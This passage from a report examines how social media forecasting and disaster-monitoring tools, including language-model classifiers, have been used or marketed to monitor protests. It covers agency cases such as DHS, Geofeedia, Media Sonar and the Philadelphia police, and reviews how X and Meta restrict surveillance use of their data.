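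It was weakest on protests that nobody had planned. It missed the start of Brazil's June 2013 protests, which began over a rise in bus fares, although it followed their growth afterwards. Other failures had simple technical causes. In March 2015 it underestimated huge demonstrations in Brazil because its rules for reading Portuguese dates had been translated from Spanish. In December 2014 it missed a one-day surge in Mexico, probably because people had written the date inside a hashtag. A current language model would probably understand both kinds of date without special rules.

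Muthiah, Butler and colleagues acknowledge that both democratic and non-democratic governments could abuse protest forecasts. They argue that the remedy is accountable government, "not outlawing science", and that a government with early notice might address a grievance before anyone has to march. Early notice might allow that, but it would also give a government time to prevent the march.

### From events to people

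EMBERS and the system by Compton and colleagues both forecast events, but the second relied heavily on data about individuals. Few posts carry coordinates, so Compton and colleagues inferred home locations for about 92 million Twitter users. They started with 17.6 million users whose location they knew from GPS or a profile. They placed each remaining user at the midpoint of that user's contacts and repeated this until the estimates settled. In a test on users whose known locations they had withheld, the median error was 6.65 kilometres. To locate a planned march, they took the midpoint of the homes of everyone who had reposted the announcement.

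They also wanted to know what kinds of people would attend, such as students or union members. To find out, they collected every reposter's posting history, as Vieweg and colleagues had done for people who posted about floods, and searched it for revealing terms. Each forecast came with links to the reposters' accounts so that an analyst could check where it came from. This is good practice, but it also gives the analyst a list of people who spread the call to protest.

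EMBERS sometimes named people in the short English summary it generated for each warning. Muthiah, Butler and colleagues print one for a protest in Caracas on February 18, 2014, which lists the opposition leader Leopoldo López among the "major players". They count identifying López and other leaders from Twitter as one of the system's successes.

Forecasters have also used political views as a predictor. In *Twitter Reveals*, Bahrami, Findik and colleagues (2018) predicted which US states would see protests on which days after the 2016 presidential election. They combined the number, tone and content of posts with Donald Trump's share of the vote in each state, reasoning that his voters were unlikely to protest against the result. Accuracy averaged over 75 percent, which is hard to interpret without knowing how common protests were. If a quarter of the state-days had one, always predicting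 "no protest" would be right 75 percent of the time. The researchers also worked after the fact and already knew which hashtags to collect, so they didn't test whether their system would have noticed that protests were coming.

While a state's vote share describes millions of people at once, *Predicting Online Protest Participation of Social Media Users* uses an individual's past posts and interactions to predict whether their next post will be a declaration of protest. Disaster agencies don't need this information about anyone, but security researchers have shown more interest in it. In *Applying Social Media Intelligence for Predicting and Identifying On-line Radicalization*, Agarwal (2015) reviewed protest forecasting and the detection of online extremists as two parts of one security field. Agarwal found only eight papers on forecasting unrest from social media, compared with more than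 40 on extremism, where a central aim is to locate users and their communities.

### What language models do with the task

All of the systems above needed experts to compile word lists or people to label posts. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) uses imaginary analysts to illustrate how the time and money required have changed. The analysts want to measure how many news articles report a protest. One works in the traditional way, spending about a year getting a grant, six months writing a definition and six months on labelling. Another spends two weeks on the definition, a day labelling a sample by hand, and $10 running a language model over the whole collection.

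Halterman and Keith's main concern is that analysts will skip the definition. Four widely used sets of rules for coding events define a protest differently. ACLED, a database of conflicts and demonstrations around the world, requires at least three people and excludes strikes, online protests and violence by protesters. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, sets no minimum size and includes both online protests and violence by protesters. People hired to label articles would ask which rule to follow, but a language model returns a label without asking. If a police analyst asks for "protests" without defining the word, the software may well include strikes, petitions and lone people with placards without anyone having decided to count them.

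Researchers have already tried switching from categories of need to categories of protest, which the disaster studies did not test. *The First Mass Protest on Threads* (2026), a study of Taiwan's Bluebird movement, used GPT-4o to sort posts into ten categories, including calls to action, condemnation and personal testimony. The researchers gave the model written rules but no examples, and it also wrote a short summary of each post.

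Even small models recognise protests well in clean text. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) had four open-weight models sort ACLED's event descriptions into six types, using 1,000 events each from Nigeria and Cameroon. The models labelled protests almost perfectly, although their overall accuracy was only 62 to 79 percent. ACLED's descriptions are summaries in consistent language, which are much easier to classify than social media posts.

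The mistakes were in deciding who had been violent. On the Nigerian events, Llama 3.2 wrongly reported violence against civilians 17.7 percentage points more often when the people involved were not state forces. Adding "unprovoked" to a description also changed the label in 21 percent of the Nigerian tests, compared with 4 percent for neutral edits. Muki and Owolabi trained two further models on 81,104 past events, which raised accuracy to between 94 and 97 percent and made the models much less sensitive to wording. A gap between state and non-state actors remained, and they conclude that current models are "not ready for unsupervised deployment".

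Posts about protests are harder to classify. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) tested models on comments about Bangladesh's July uprising and found that they often missed sarcasm. Models of a different type made the same errors, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the comments. Results also depend on how each category is defined. In *Zero-shot narrative detection in social messaging* (2026), language models identified political narratives better when given descriptions written by a person than when given only the narratives' titles. Descriptions written by a model often changed the meaning slightly and could make the results worse.

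Most of these models are small or a generation or two old, and stronger ones would probably do better, at least on sarcasm. Better language understanding helps less with forecasting. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti, 2026) forecasts roadblocks on Bolivia's main highways from news headlines, using pretrained language models to measure how close each headline is to reporting a blockade. One day ahead, the paper's preferred version predicted 78 percent of the days with a roadblock, and 51 percent of its roadblock predictions were correct. Roadblocks occurred on about 40 percent of days, so predicting one every day would have been correct about 40 percent of the time.

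The headlines alone did no better than chance, and became useful only when combined with the seasonal pattern of past roadblocks. A standard statistical model that used no text was slightly better at telling roadblock days from others one day ahead, though its probabilities were less reliable. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti say their system is for planning freight and should not be used to criminalise protest, but the same forecasts would also help police decide where to go.

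### Looking for a few threats among many protesters

Bahrami and colleagues justify forecasting protests partly by the violence and destruction that can accompany them. Finding people who intend violence is a very different task from finding protests, because such people are so rare. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose people write a million posts about a protest and 10 of them are real threats. A classifier catches 95 percent of the threats and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless posts, which would be an excellent result for any of the systems in this section. It finds 9 or 10 of the threats but also flags about 10,000 harmless posts, so only about one flagged post in 1,050 is a real threat. At a minute per post, reading all the flagged posts would take one person about four working weeks.

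The published scores don't show this problem because researchers usually test on collections where relevant posts are common. In the Arabic study by Mishler and colleagues, 62 percent of the labelled posts were relevant. The filter's precision and recall imply that it wrongly accepted about a fifth of the irrelevant posts. If only 1 percent of posts were relevant and the filter made errors at the same rates, its precision would fall from 0.88 to about 0.04.

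A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but not enough. For half of the flagged posts in the example to be real threats, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless posts while still catching as many threats. Rechecking the flagged posts with a second classifier of the same quality would cut the 10,000 false alarms to 100, but only if the two made unrelated mistakes. Two language models that both miss sarcasm, for example, will flag many of the same jokes.

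The people behind the 10,000 posts only wrote about a protest, but a police analyst may now open their accounts, look up their names or keep a record of the flag. The risk is greater if the analyst trusts the software. Muki and Owolabi warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer even when local knowledge contradicts it. An analyst who knew the classifier was "95 percent accurate" might easily assume a flagged person was probably dangerous, when the chance in this example is about 0.1 percent.

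Some people are also falsely flagged more than others. If errors are random, somebody who writes 100 harmless posts about the protest has a 63 percent chance of at least one false flag, so organisers are affected most because they post most. Real errors aren't random, and people who are often sarcastic, quote angry lyrics or write in a dialect that the model handles badly would probably be flagged repeatedly.

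A false alarm does much less harm in a flood than at a protest. If the software mistakes a joke about a leaking roof for a call for help, a duty officer loses a few minutes and the author may get a puzzling reply. An emergency office can reasonably set the software to catch as many calls for help as possible, as Molek and colleagues recommend. Using the same setting to search for threats at a protest would lead police to look into many more innocent people.

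Posts about a protest are plentiful, so software can find them accurately and with few resources. The same system therefore tracks lawful demonstrations well but is poor at detecting the rare threats that would best justify using it.

### How much work the change takes

In 2012, Muthiah, Huang and colleagues spent three months writing their planned-protest program and two months testing it, even with commercial language software and the expertise of political scientists. With a current language model, a disaster system could probably start sorting posts about protests within a day, and a careful version would take a few weeks, most of it spent defining what counts as a protest. Inferring individuals' views and mapping who influences whom still take more work, because they require data that a flood map doesn't need.

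It isn't practical to build a capable model that can read disaster posts but not protest posts. A model that can tell a call for help from a report that help has arrived can also tell a call to march from a report of a march. The difference is in the operator's instructions, which the model's developer can see only if the model runs on the developer's own service.

The person-level functions are easier to restrict because they depend on posting histories, contact lists and links to accounts, which platforms and vendors can withhold. Disaster tools would lose a little data, such as the users' home towns that helped to locate earthquakes. Event-level forecasting is much harder to prevent. When EMBERS ran without any social media, recall fell by a third but lead time rose by 30 percent, because organisers had announced so many protests in the news.

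## Agencies that turned disaster or emergency monitoring on protests

Agencies in the United States and Canada have monitored protests under programmes they justified as emergency work. In a few cases, an office extended monitoring it had set up for disasters. More often, the agency used a general social media search tool that a company had marketed to police partly for emergencies. A rule written for disaster products would cover the first kind of case but not the second. Nearly all the evidence comes from public records requests and leaks, so it is strongest for the agencies that someone thought to ask about.

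### Homeland Security, from Haiti to Ferguson

The Department of Homeland Security's *Haiti Social Media Disaster Monitoring Initiative* (2010) is a privacy impact assessment, which sets out what personal information a programme may handle. The department issued it on January 21, nine days after the earthquake. It allowed staff at the National Operations Center to collect only information directly related to the response, recovery and rebuilding in Haiti. They could read public forums, blogs and message boards, but they could not open accounts and had to delete any personal information they received. The permission lasted 90 days.

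The center's analysts used public search engines and content aggregators, which show material from many sites in one window, rather than special software. Only an instruction to staff limited the monitoring to the earthquake.

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Wait, don't change the channel!* (2010), a legal blogger criticized the limits, complaining that the department seemed to be planning a new assessment for every event. That would slow the use of social media in the first hours, when it helps most. The nine-day wait over Haiti supports this criticism.

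After Haiti, the department wrote two more of these short-lived assessments, one on February 10 for the Winter Olympics, a planned gathering rather than a disaster, and one on April 29 for the BP oil spill. On June 22, five months after the Haiti assessment, it issued an assessment, later reposted by the blog Mikiverse Politics (2012), that covered standing monitoring. This removed the delay, but it also meant that nobody had to name a disaster before monitoring could start.

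The method hardly changed afterwards. According to an April 2013 update quoted by beSpacific, a blog on law and technology, analysts still used only public search tools, copied what they needed into a reporting application, and did not store the rest. The rule on personal information did change. In a Federal Register notice, the Department of Homeland Security (2015) revised a system of records that by then covered at least six categories of people. It clarified how one category applied to newscasters and on-scene reporters, and extended another to current and former public officials who might be victims of an incident.

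The Intercept's *Feds Regularly Monitored Black Lives Matter Since Ferguson* (2015) drew on hundreds of documents from the Office of Operations Coordination, the part of the department that runs the center. The documents begin in August 2014, when protests and riots followed the police shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. An officer at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the department's disaster agency, used Twitter and Vine to follow the riots. A few days later, staff forwarded a list of cities where people planned silent vigils, with the note "for your situational awareness".

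The most closely tracked protest was a march in Washington on April 29, 2015. A FEMA watch desk compiled live updates and maps of the protesters' movements, and the department released over 40 pages of them. The FBI had said in a bulletin the day before that it had no information suggesting that anyone planned violence, but was concerned that outsiders might use the event to commit violence. The local emergency management agency, which the department funds, also decided to monitor three other events, including a funk music parade and a breast cancer fundraising walk, in case unrest spread from Baltimore.

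PEN America, a writers' organisation, pointed to other documents showing that the department watched individuals in the movement, including the activist DeRay Mckesson.

The department's spokesman, S.Y. Lee, told The Intercept that it provides no resources to monitor "any specific planned or spontaneous protest". He cited Section 515 of the Homeland Security Act, which the Haiti assessment also gave as its authority. His denial is hard to reconcile with 40 pages about one march. At the time, Section 515 covered only disasters and terrorism, not events such as a silent vigil. Baher Azmy of the Center for Constitutional Rights argued that "situational awareness" had become another name for watching people.

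The department used its disaster monitoring offices and their legal mandate to monitor protests. There was no disaster software to repurpose. It isn't clear how much of the protest reporting came from the standing programme and how much from FEMA's watch desks, which may have had their own instructions.

US Customs and Border Protection also used the programme's name for its own assessment, the Department of Homeland Security's *Publicly Available Social Media Monitoring and Situational Awareness Initiative* (2019). The agency linked its monitoring to the safety of its facilities, not to any disaster.

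### A Canadian emergency centre

Canada's Government Operations Centre coordinates the federal response to floods, fires and other emergencies. In June 2014 the Ottawa Citizen reported on an email in which the centre asked federal departments to help it compile a list of all known demonstrations. It would share the list with partners and keep anything it couldn't share for its own situational awareness. Documents the government gave Parliament that September showed that the centre had collected reports on roughly 800 demonstrations and other public events since 2006.

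As in Washington, an office responsible for all hazards treated demonstrations as one of them. But the reports came from departments and police, and neither the email nor the list shows that the centre used software to search social media posts for protests. The Canadian case is therefore good evidence about how emergency offices behave but not about monitoring tools.

### Geofeedia

Geofeedia, a Chicago company, made a product that found social media posts by location. According to Built In Chicago, a local technology news site, one of its founders was experimenting with platforms' APIs in 2011 when he found that he could gather public posts to within about 15 feet of a building. The company's first big market was journalists rather than disaster agencies or police. It received 1,700 inquiries within 24 hours of an article about the product in May 2012, and the BBC used the product to map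 posts along the route of Margaret Thatcher's funeral in 2013. By then, its chief executive, Phil Harris, was also recommending it to public safety officials for use "during a natural disaster".

The mapping company Esri also emphasized emergencies when it announced plans to put Geofeedia's posts on its own maps, which would let public safety staff watch live emergency data. Geofeedia was a general tool, although its sellers described it in terms of emergencies. Because it searched by place, it also suited protests, where it could pick up everyone in the crowd who posted with a location, whatever they were posting about.

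#### What the California records showed

In the summer of 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in California asked 63 police departments, sheriffs and district attorneys for records on monitoring software. The ACLU of Northern California's *Police Use of Social Media Surveillance Software is Escalating* gave the first results. According to The Washington Times (2016), 52 agencies had replied by October, of which 21 had such tools and 13 had used Geofeedia. No agency produced a policy limiting how staff could use the software, and the ACLU found no sign of public notice or a vote by lawmakers.

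The company's own sales messages promoted the product for monitoring protests. A representative suggested that police in San Jose use it to watch the "Ferguson situation", about 2,000 miles away. Another message offered the San Diego sheriff a collection of posts made after a grand jury declined to indict the officer who shot Brown. The company also invited the Los Angeles district attorney to learn how Baltimore had stayed "one step ahead of the rioters", and its marketing material listed unions and activist groups as "overt threats". As late as July 11, 2016, the company emailed the Sacramento district attorney's office to recommend the product for monitoring protests. The ACLU of Northern California (2016) cited that email in a letter to Twitter.

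The evidence of how police used the software is thinner than the evidence of what the company offered them, which comes from sales messages. San Jose police monitored South Asian, Muslim and Sikh protesters within days of getting the software. The ACLU wrote in its letter that Oakland police had monitored peaceful protests, but according to the newspaper report quoted in the letter's footnote, police had used the tool on large public gatherings, "possibly including political protests". The letter's source for Baltimore is firmer. The Baltimore Sun reported that police used Geofeedia at protests, as well as at marathons, Fourth of July events and the St. Patrick's Day parade.

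#### Baltimore

Technical.ly's *Police worked with social media company to track protestors during unrest* (2016) describes the fullest account of Geofeedia's use on a protest, a "case study" that the company wrote about the Baltimore County police. In April 2015 Freddie Gray died after an injury in police custody, and the county police were among the agencies that came into the city during the unrest. They had renewed their Geofeedia contract a week before. The company's staff offered to draw perimeters around key locations, set up automatic alerts and send posts straight to a detective sergeant's team by email and text.

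The posts appeared on eight large television screens at a command post in an emergency operations center. The case study claims that officers also ran photos from social media through facial recognition to find "rioters with outstanding warrants" and arrest them from the crowd.

The rioting in Baltimore that week gave the emergency operations center good reason to be open and to want a live feed from the streets. That reason does not cover using posts to pick someone out of the crowd on an old warrant, because that is not event monitoring.

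Parts of the case study may be untrue. David Rocah of the ACLU of Maryland told Graham and Janis, two reporters at The Real News Network, that the document described events nobody had ever reported, including police intercepting young people who had hijacked a bus and were carrying backpacks full of rocks. Rocah found it inconceivable that this could have happened without a public report, and he said "if that's true" when discussing the facial recognition. Geofeedia wrote the document to win customers, so it had a motive to exaggerate. The basic claim, that county police used the tool during the unrest, doesn't depend on those details.

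#### What the platforms supplied, and the cut-off

Geofeedia got most of its posts from three platforms. Matt Cagle, an attorney at the ACLU of Northern California, worked out its arrangements with them from the company's emails to police.

| Platform | What Geofeedia received | What the feed was for | When access ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | A stream of public posts, with any location attached | General use by software developers | September 19, 2016 |
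| Facebook | A ranked feed of public posts on a topic, such as a hashtag, event or place | Media companies and brands | September 19, 2016 |
| Twitter | Searchable access to its database of public posts, through a subsidiary, but not the firehose | Commercial customers | October 11, 2016 |

Facebook and Instagram, which Facebook owns, acted after the ACLU showed them its findings. Twitter had added contract terms against surveillance in February 2016, but Geofeedia was still marketing its product for protests when it wrote to Sacramento in July. A civil liberties group's request to a district attorney's office exposed the breach before Twitter's own checks did. Twitter sent Geofeedia a cease and desist letter when it learned of the marketing, but suspended its access only on the day the ACLU published.

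A Geofeedia employee told police that the company had a "confidential legally binding agreement with Facebook", and another email promised access to private information. A Washington Post report carried by the Anchorage Daily News noted that nobody could independently verify either claim. Harris told CNNMoney in a statement (*Facebook, Twitter block social media surveillance tool*) that Geofeedia had clear policies to stop customers from identifying people by race, religion or political beliefs. If so, its sales staff were ignoring them or had decided that following a protest was different from identifying the protesters.

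After the firm lost the feeds, 31 of its 60 employees lost their jobs, according to International Business Times UK's *CIA-backed firm that aided police surveillance axes staff*, and Harris said the firm would change direction. A source at the San Diego County sheriff's office told the television station 10News that the cut-off had made the tool useless, and a Maryland police chief later argued that the tool could have helped prevent a shooting.

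The cut-off also ended any use of Geofeedia in disasters. The company said customers had used its software during Hurricane Matthew, which hit the southeastern United States only days before Twitter acted, but it gave no details, so it's hard to know how much emergency managers lost. The platforms withdrew the data from every customer because they supplied one feed to the vendor and couldn't see which of its clients were using it to monitor a flood. The same Washington Post report names the Red Cross, which watches for crises, among Twitter's data customers, and a direct customer with a single purpose was much easier for the platform to keep.

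#### Boston

The Boston Regional Intelligence Center, which Boston police run, used Geofeedia between 2014 and 2016. It is a fusion center, one of the US offices where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. Records that the ACLU of Massachusetts published in 2018 show that the center's search terms included the hashtags #BlackLivesMatter and #MuslimLivesMatter, the word "protest", and ordinary Arabic words such as "ummah", meaning the Muslim community. The software also picked up a post by a city councillor, Tito Jackson.

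The search terms are stronger evidence than a sales email because the center's own staff used them. They also show that Geofeedia worked as a keyword monitor as well as a map. The center's job was crime and terrorism, and nothing in the terms suggested an emergency. In Boston, then, an intelligence office used a general tool rather than converting one from disaster work.

### Media Sonar

Media Sonar, founded in Ontario in 2012, sold a similar service that searched mostly Twitter. Its promotional material listed search terms for police. *Twitter Pulls Data Access for Police Surveillance Tools* (Morris, 2016) reports that these included terms for drugs, bullying and prostitution, but also "policebrutality", "Dissent" and "justiceformike". One section of the list was headed "Mike Brown Related". One of the company's founders wrote to police in Fresno, California, that its keywords could help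 identify "illegal activity and threats to public safety".

The Daily Dot reported, based on documents that it and others had obtained, that officers could use the software to build a file on a person of interest from their posts, contacts and usual locations, as well as monitor events. The company advertised that this could help them "avoid the warrant process". In its terms, the company told customers not to name the product in court and to call it a "proprietary search engine" or "internet tools".

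At least 19 local governments each spent $10,000 or more on Media Sonar's software between 2014 and 2016. In the records, police departments listed disaster response among their reasons for buying it, along with finding witnesses and protecting visiting dignitaries. The list looks more like a purchase request than a description of what officers did. Emergencies were a selling point, as they had been for Geofeedia, but nothing in the list suggests that Media Sonar had designed the product for floods or fires.

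The evidence that anyone used the protest keywords is weaker than accounts of the case often suggest. Fresno police had only a free trial. In Government Technology's *ACLU Criticizes Fresno, Calif., PD for Social Media Surveillance System*, Sergeant Steve Casto said that officers had never searched for terms related to Black Lives Matter, and the 88 pages that the department released don't show that they did. In his post on the Fresno records, Cagle pointed out that activists were protesting in the city during the trial, which is a reason to worry but not proof. Like the Geofeedia sales emails, the Fresno case is therefore evidence of what a vendor encouraged police to do.

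Twitter ended Media Sonar's access in October 2016, and a Facebook spokesperson told VICE that Facebook had banned the company too (*Facebook Banned This Canadian Surveillance Company From Accessing Its Data*). Experts quoted in meadowlakeNOW's *Experts divided on social media surveillance* (2017) disagreed over whether the company deserved to lose access. Engadget (2017) relayed a report that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and the Toronto police were most likely customers, but that wouldn't show that either force had used the software to follow a protest.

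### Los Angeles and the Postal Service

Other suppliers met police demand after the cut-offs of 2016. The Intercept (2020) reported that Dataminr sent police the locations of Black Lives Matter demonstrations during the 2020 protests over the killing of George Floyd, although the company described its police service as alerts about emergencies such as fires and shootings. The Los Angeles Police Department tried several products around the same time. Records that the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute in New York, obtained by suing the department show that these included ABTShield, from a Polish company that specialised in detecting bots and disinformation.

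ABTShield, which had no connection with disasters, was tried for about a month in the autumn of 2020. The company sent the department nearly two million tweets from across the country, on subjects including civil unrest, American policing and domestic extremism. Even at five seconds each, one officer would have needed more than a year of full-time work to read them. The trial therefore probably produced little that anyone acted on, but it still gave the department a large collection of people's opinions about the police.

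The Postal Inspection Service, the police arm of the US Postal Service, ran the Internet Covert Operations Program, whose stated purpose was to protect postal workers, buildings and the mail. Yahoo News revealed in April 2021 that the programme's analysts had used posts from Facebook, Parler and Telegram to write a bulletin about protests planned for March 20 that year. The bulletin went out through Homeland Security's fusion centers. The analysts acknowledged in it that they had no intelligence to suggest the threats they mentioned were genuine.

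The service's inspector general reviewed the programme in 2022 and found that some of its keyword searches between February and April 2021 exceeded the service's authority because the keywords, which included "protest", had no connection to the mail. The programme's stated purpose was to protect staff and property, much like the one Customs and Border Protection had given in 2019. That purpose can justify watching almost any crowd, since most cities have a post office near the route of a march. The analysts did not use a disaster tool here either. They had bought a general search product, and nothing in it limited their searches to topics related to the mail.

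### Philadelphia and the opponents of data centers

In the most recent case, analysts at the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department, issued a bulletin on December 4, 2025, warning that "domestic violent extremists" were probably interested in attacking AI data centers. They sent it to police agencies through the national fusion center network. Sledge and Biddle (2026) published the bulletin the following June in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*.

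The bulletin combined threats with ordinary politics. It described a "potential for significant pushback" against data centers planned nearby, in the form of vandalism, protests or "more disruptive First Amendment activity", and treated such disruptive activity as an indicator of extremist risk. It cited a Facebook meme and references to an anti-robot movement in the novel *Dune*. It also cited posts about burning data centers down or carrying explosives to them. Police would be negligent to ignore a serious post of that kind, but it is difficult to tell which posts are serious. The analysts admitted that they had no specific information on plans to attack any site in the area, and they gave their assessment "medium confidence".

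The headline of The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026) goes a little further than the police bulletin it describes. According to the article, the bulletin drew on online news articles, a journal article and open-source reports from the Department of Homeland Security, so some of the posts may have come from those reports and not from a search done for the bulletin. The Inquirer couldn't independently verify the bulletin, and the police spokesman, Sergeant Eric Gripp, declined to discuss it or say whether the monitoring continues. He said such assessments "provide situational awareness" and don't treat protected speech as a crime.

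Philadelphia took its justification from emergency work but did not repurpose a disaster tool, and the records don't identify any monitoring software. Brendan McQuade, a researcher who studies fusion centers, explained to The Intercept in 2015 how that justification arose. He said the government set up the centers to fight terrorism, found too little terrorism to occupy them, and widened their remit to all crimes, all threats and all hazards. Gizmodo noted that the FBI, Homeland Security and other fusion centers have also written reports on people they call "anti-tech extremists".

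## Platform rules on who may use posts, and for what

In 2016, social media platforms cut off Geofeedia's access to most of its data without a court order or a new law. A platform can do this to any vendor that collects posts through its API, because the vendor must first accept a contract. The contract can restrict what the vendor does even with posts that anyone can read in a browser. Twitter relied on this in its November 2016 announcement, quoted by The Daily Dot, which said that people's choice to post publicly did not change its policy on surveillance.

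### How X controls access

Anyone who wants to use the API of X (Twitter until 2023) must first tell the company in writing what they plan to do with it. Under X's *Developer Policy*, that description is binding, and developers need new approval before using posts for another purpose. According to Levinson-Waldman and Dyson's *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission* (2022), a Brennan Center submission, Twitter began requiring every developer to apply in July 2018. Large customers sign an enterprise licence, and X approves each of their applications by signing an order. Adding another company's technology also needs approval, so a flood-mapping vendor should ask X before connecting an outside language model to its product.

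A vendor approved to map floods therefore has no permission to map marches with the same feed. Whether X would notice the switch depends on how the vendor collects posts. A vendor that searches by keyword sends its search terms to X, which could easily tell "flood" from the name of a march. A vendor that buys the firehose searches it on its own computers, where X can't see the terms. So X can probably check its small customers quite well, but it knows least about how the vendors with the most data use it.

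X can also audit a developer's records for the previous two years. Under the 2018 and 2020 agreements, Twitter could do this at any time. The current agreement, X (2025), limits X to one audit every twelve months unless it has reasonable cause to suspect a breach.

If X reasonably believes that a developer has broken the rules, it can suspend access without notice. Enterprise customers normally get 30 days to fix a breach, but not if they break the rules on surveillance or government customers. In those cases X can end the contract at once, require the vendor to delete every post it holds, and demand the fees for the rest of the term. Only X can impose these penalties. Protesters whose posts a vendor passes to police are not parties to the contract, so they can complain to X but probably can't enforce the contract.

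### What X forbids

One section of X's page on restricted uses covers both disaster response and protest surveillance. X says its data saved lives when Jakarta flooded and helped the US Geological Survey follow earthquakes. The section also prohibits "tracking, alerting, or monitoring sensitive events", such as protests, rallies and community organizing meetings, and bars any entity from using X's data for surveillance.

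X's agreement dated October 17, 2025 bans monitoring sensitive events "unless explicitly approved by X in writing". The enterprise licence has the same exception, but the page on restricted uses doesn't mention it, so a reader of that page would conclude that no company can get permission, although X could give it to anyone. The enterprise licence also makes its own terms confidential, so if X did approve a vendor to monitor protests, the public would probably not find out.

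The ban applies to everyone who uses the API, including university researchers and rights groups that count protests to document how the police respond. X also bans most of the person-level functions that distinguish protest systems from disaster systems. Developers may not infer someone's political beliefs or trade union membership, build profiles of individuals, track activist groups or use facial recognition. They need a person's consent to link an account to a real identity, unless they rely on public information or information the person gave them directly.

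X allows heat maps of combined activity, and gives the example of a map showing how many people in a city are using a hashtag. If the hashtag belongs to a march, X's rule on location data permits the map, but its rule on sensitive events, which covers protests, forbids it. A designer who shows only counts and stores no names can therefore comply with most of X's rules but still break that one.

#### Government customers

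Vendors that show X posts to government users must have an enterprise plan. They must name each government customer when they apply, and tell X about new customers or uses before supplying any posts. X can refuse any customer or use. These disclosures give X information that platforms lacked in 2016, when they couldn't see which of Geofeedia's clients were monitoring a flood.

X also bars vendors from supplying any government body "whose primary function or mission includes conducting surveillance or gathering intelligence". That sentence contains no exception for written approval. It presumably covers a fusion center, even one that is helping with a flood. Whether it covers a city police department is less clear, because intelligence is only some of the department's work. An emergency operations center is even harder to classify, because the customer is an emergency office but police analysts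 may be looking at the same screen.

### How the wording changed after 2016

In October 2016, the ACLU of Northern California wrote to Twitter asking it to adopt clear public rules and to refuse data to developers who had police clients and allowed their products to be used for surveillance. Twitter's *Developer Policy* (2016), in effect from September 30 that year, restricted linking posts to an identifiable person but had no rule on surveillance or protests, so developers would have had to look for a ban in their contracts.

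Twitter responded in November. Silicon UK's *Twitter Touts Anti-Snooping Developer Agenda* quotes Chris Moody, a Twitter vice president, who called using its data to track or profile protesters and activists "absolutely unacceptable and prohibited". Moody's statement was about people, but the *Developer Agreement* (2017) that followed also covered "sensitive events". Twitter has since revised that rule.

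| Date of agreement | Who may not monitor protests | What the ban covers | Exception with written approval | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 18, 2017 | Public bodies and companies that serve them | Tracking, alerting or other monitoring, for surveillance purposes | No | No audit clause |
| May 25, 2018 | The same | The same | No | At any time, with notice |
| March 10, 2020 | Anyone | Monitoring | Yes | At any time, with notice |
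| October 17, 2025 | Anyone | Monitoring | Yes | Once a year, or more often with reasonable cause |

Twitter's *Developer Agreement* (2018) does not include the exception, but its *Developer Agreement and Policy* (2020) does, so Twitter added it between the two, well before Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. Twitter extended the ban from public bodies to everyone in the same period. That might explain the exception, since a sociologist studying marches would otherwise have had no way to get permission.

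Two other changes weakened the rule. The contract no longer mentions "alerting", though X still uses the word on its page about restricted uses. A vendor that sells alerts, as Dataminr does, could argue that sending one about a march is not "monitoring" it. The 2017 and 2018 agreements barred developers from giving posts to anyone they reasonably believed would use them to violate the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Twitter left this out of the corresponding clause in 2020.

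### Meta's rule

Facebook, now part of Meta, followed Twitter in March 2017, when its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, announced that developers could not use data from Facebook or Instagram "to provide tools that are used for surveillance". As Levinson-Waldman and Dyson point out, the company didn't define surveillance. Meta's Platform Terms, which took effect on August 31, 2020, gave a partial definition that includes processing data on people, groups or events for law enforcement or national security purposes.

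X's rule on protests depends on what a customer is monitoring, while Meta's depends mostly on the customer's purpose. A security company that uses posts to track a march for a shopping centre clearly breaks X's rule. Because no police force is involved, whether it breaks Meta's terms would depend on whether the work counts as surveillance. X praises uses such as searching posts for flooded streets, but if police did this for an evacuation, Meta would have to decide whether that was a law enforcement purpose.

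Meta checks compliance mainly by relying on developers' own statements. Developers complete a yearly form confirming that they follow the terms. They answer a direct question about surveillance only in a separate assessment, which Meta typically requires when an app requests more sensitive data. Levinson-Waldman and Dyson could not find out what Meta would do to a developer who lied on the yearly form.

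### Enforcement

In November 2016, Twitter promised to put more resources into investigating misuse of its data. *Twitter Warns Developers About Misusing Data* (Roberts, 2016) reported that the company would expand and speed up its efforts to punish offenders. Twitter had already cut off Geofeedia, Snaptrends and Media Sonar. Snaptrends, whose software let police follow hashtags within a chosen area, reportedly laid off its whole staff that October, but its website was still advertising social media data collection in 2022.

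Few later penalties are public. In the best documented case, Twitter told the Guardian in December 2021 that it had cut off ABTShield, a Polish company whose product the Los Angeles police had tried about a year earlier, in 2020. Levinson-Waldman and Dyson doubt that the public would have heard of this if a reporter hadn't asked. During the trial, the police had ABTShield follow at least three accounts, two run by antifascist groups and one that gave live updates on protests. ABTShield claimed to collect tweets through Twitter's API. If so, the 2020 agreement required it to tell Twitter about its police customer, so either it didn't or Twitter knew and let the trial go ahead.

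That same month, Meta removed about 200 accounts run by Cobwebs, a company that sells police a tool for monitoring places, keywords and profiles. Meta acted on its own investigation of the surveillance industry. It isn't publicly known whether Cobwebs had other accounts.

Other apparent breaches are impossible to judge from outside. In May 2022, NC4, an alert service owned by the emergency notification company Everbridge, reported that protesters planned a demonstration at an address in Los Angeles and warned of possible disruption. The event was a community meeting about how the city's police monitor social media, and a Brennan Center lawyer spoke at it. Twitter lists community organizing meetings as an example of a sensitive event. But NC4 gave its source only as "social media", so outsiders can't tell which platform's rules, if any, it broke.

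By November 2022, Levinson-Waldman and Dyson had found at least six monitoring tools that still drew on Facebook, Instagram or Twitter and had police contracts. One was Dataminr, an official Twitter partner with access to the firehose. Twitter considered Dataminr's work consistent with its policies, so it had never limited that access. In 2020, a Twitter executive told the Wall Street Journal that surveillance meant continuing to monitor specific people and organizations. That definition is much narrower than the one in Twitter's contract, which also covers events.

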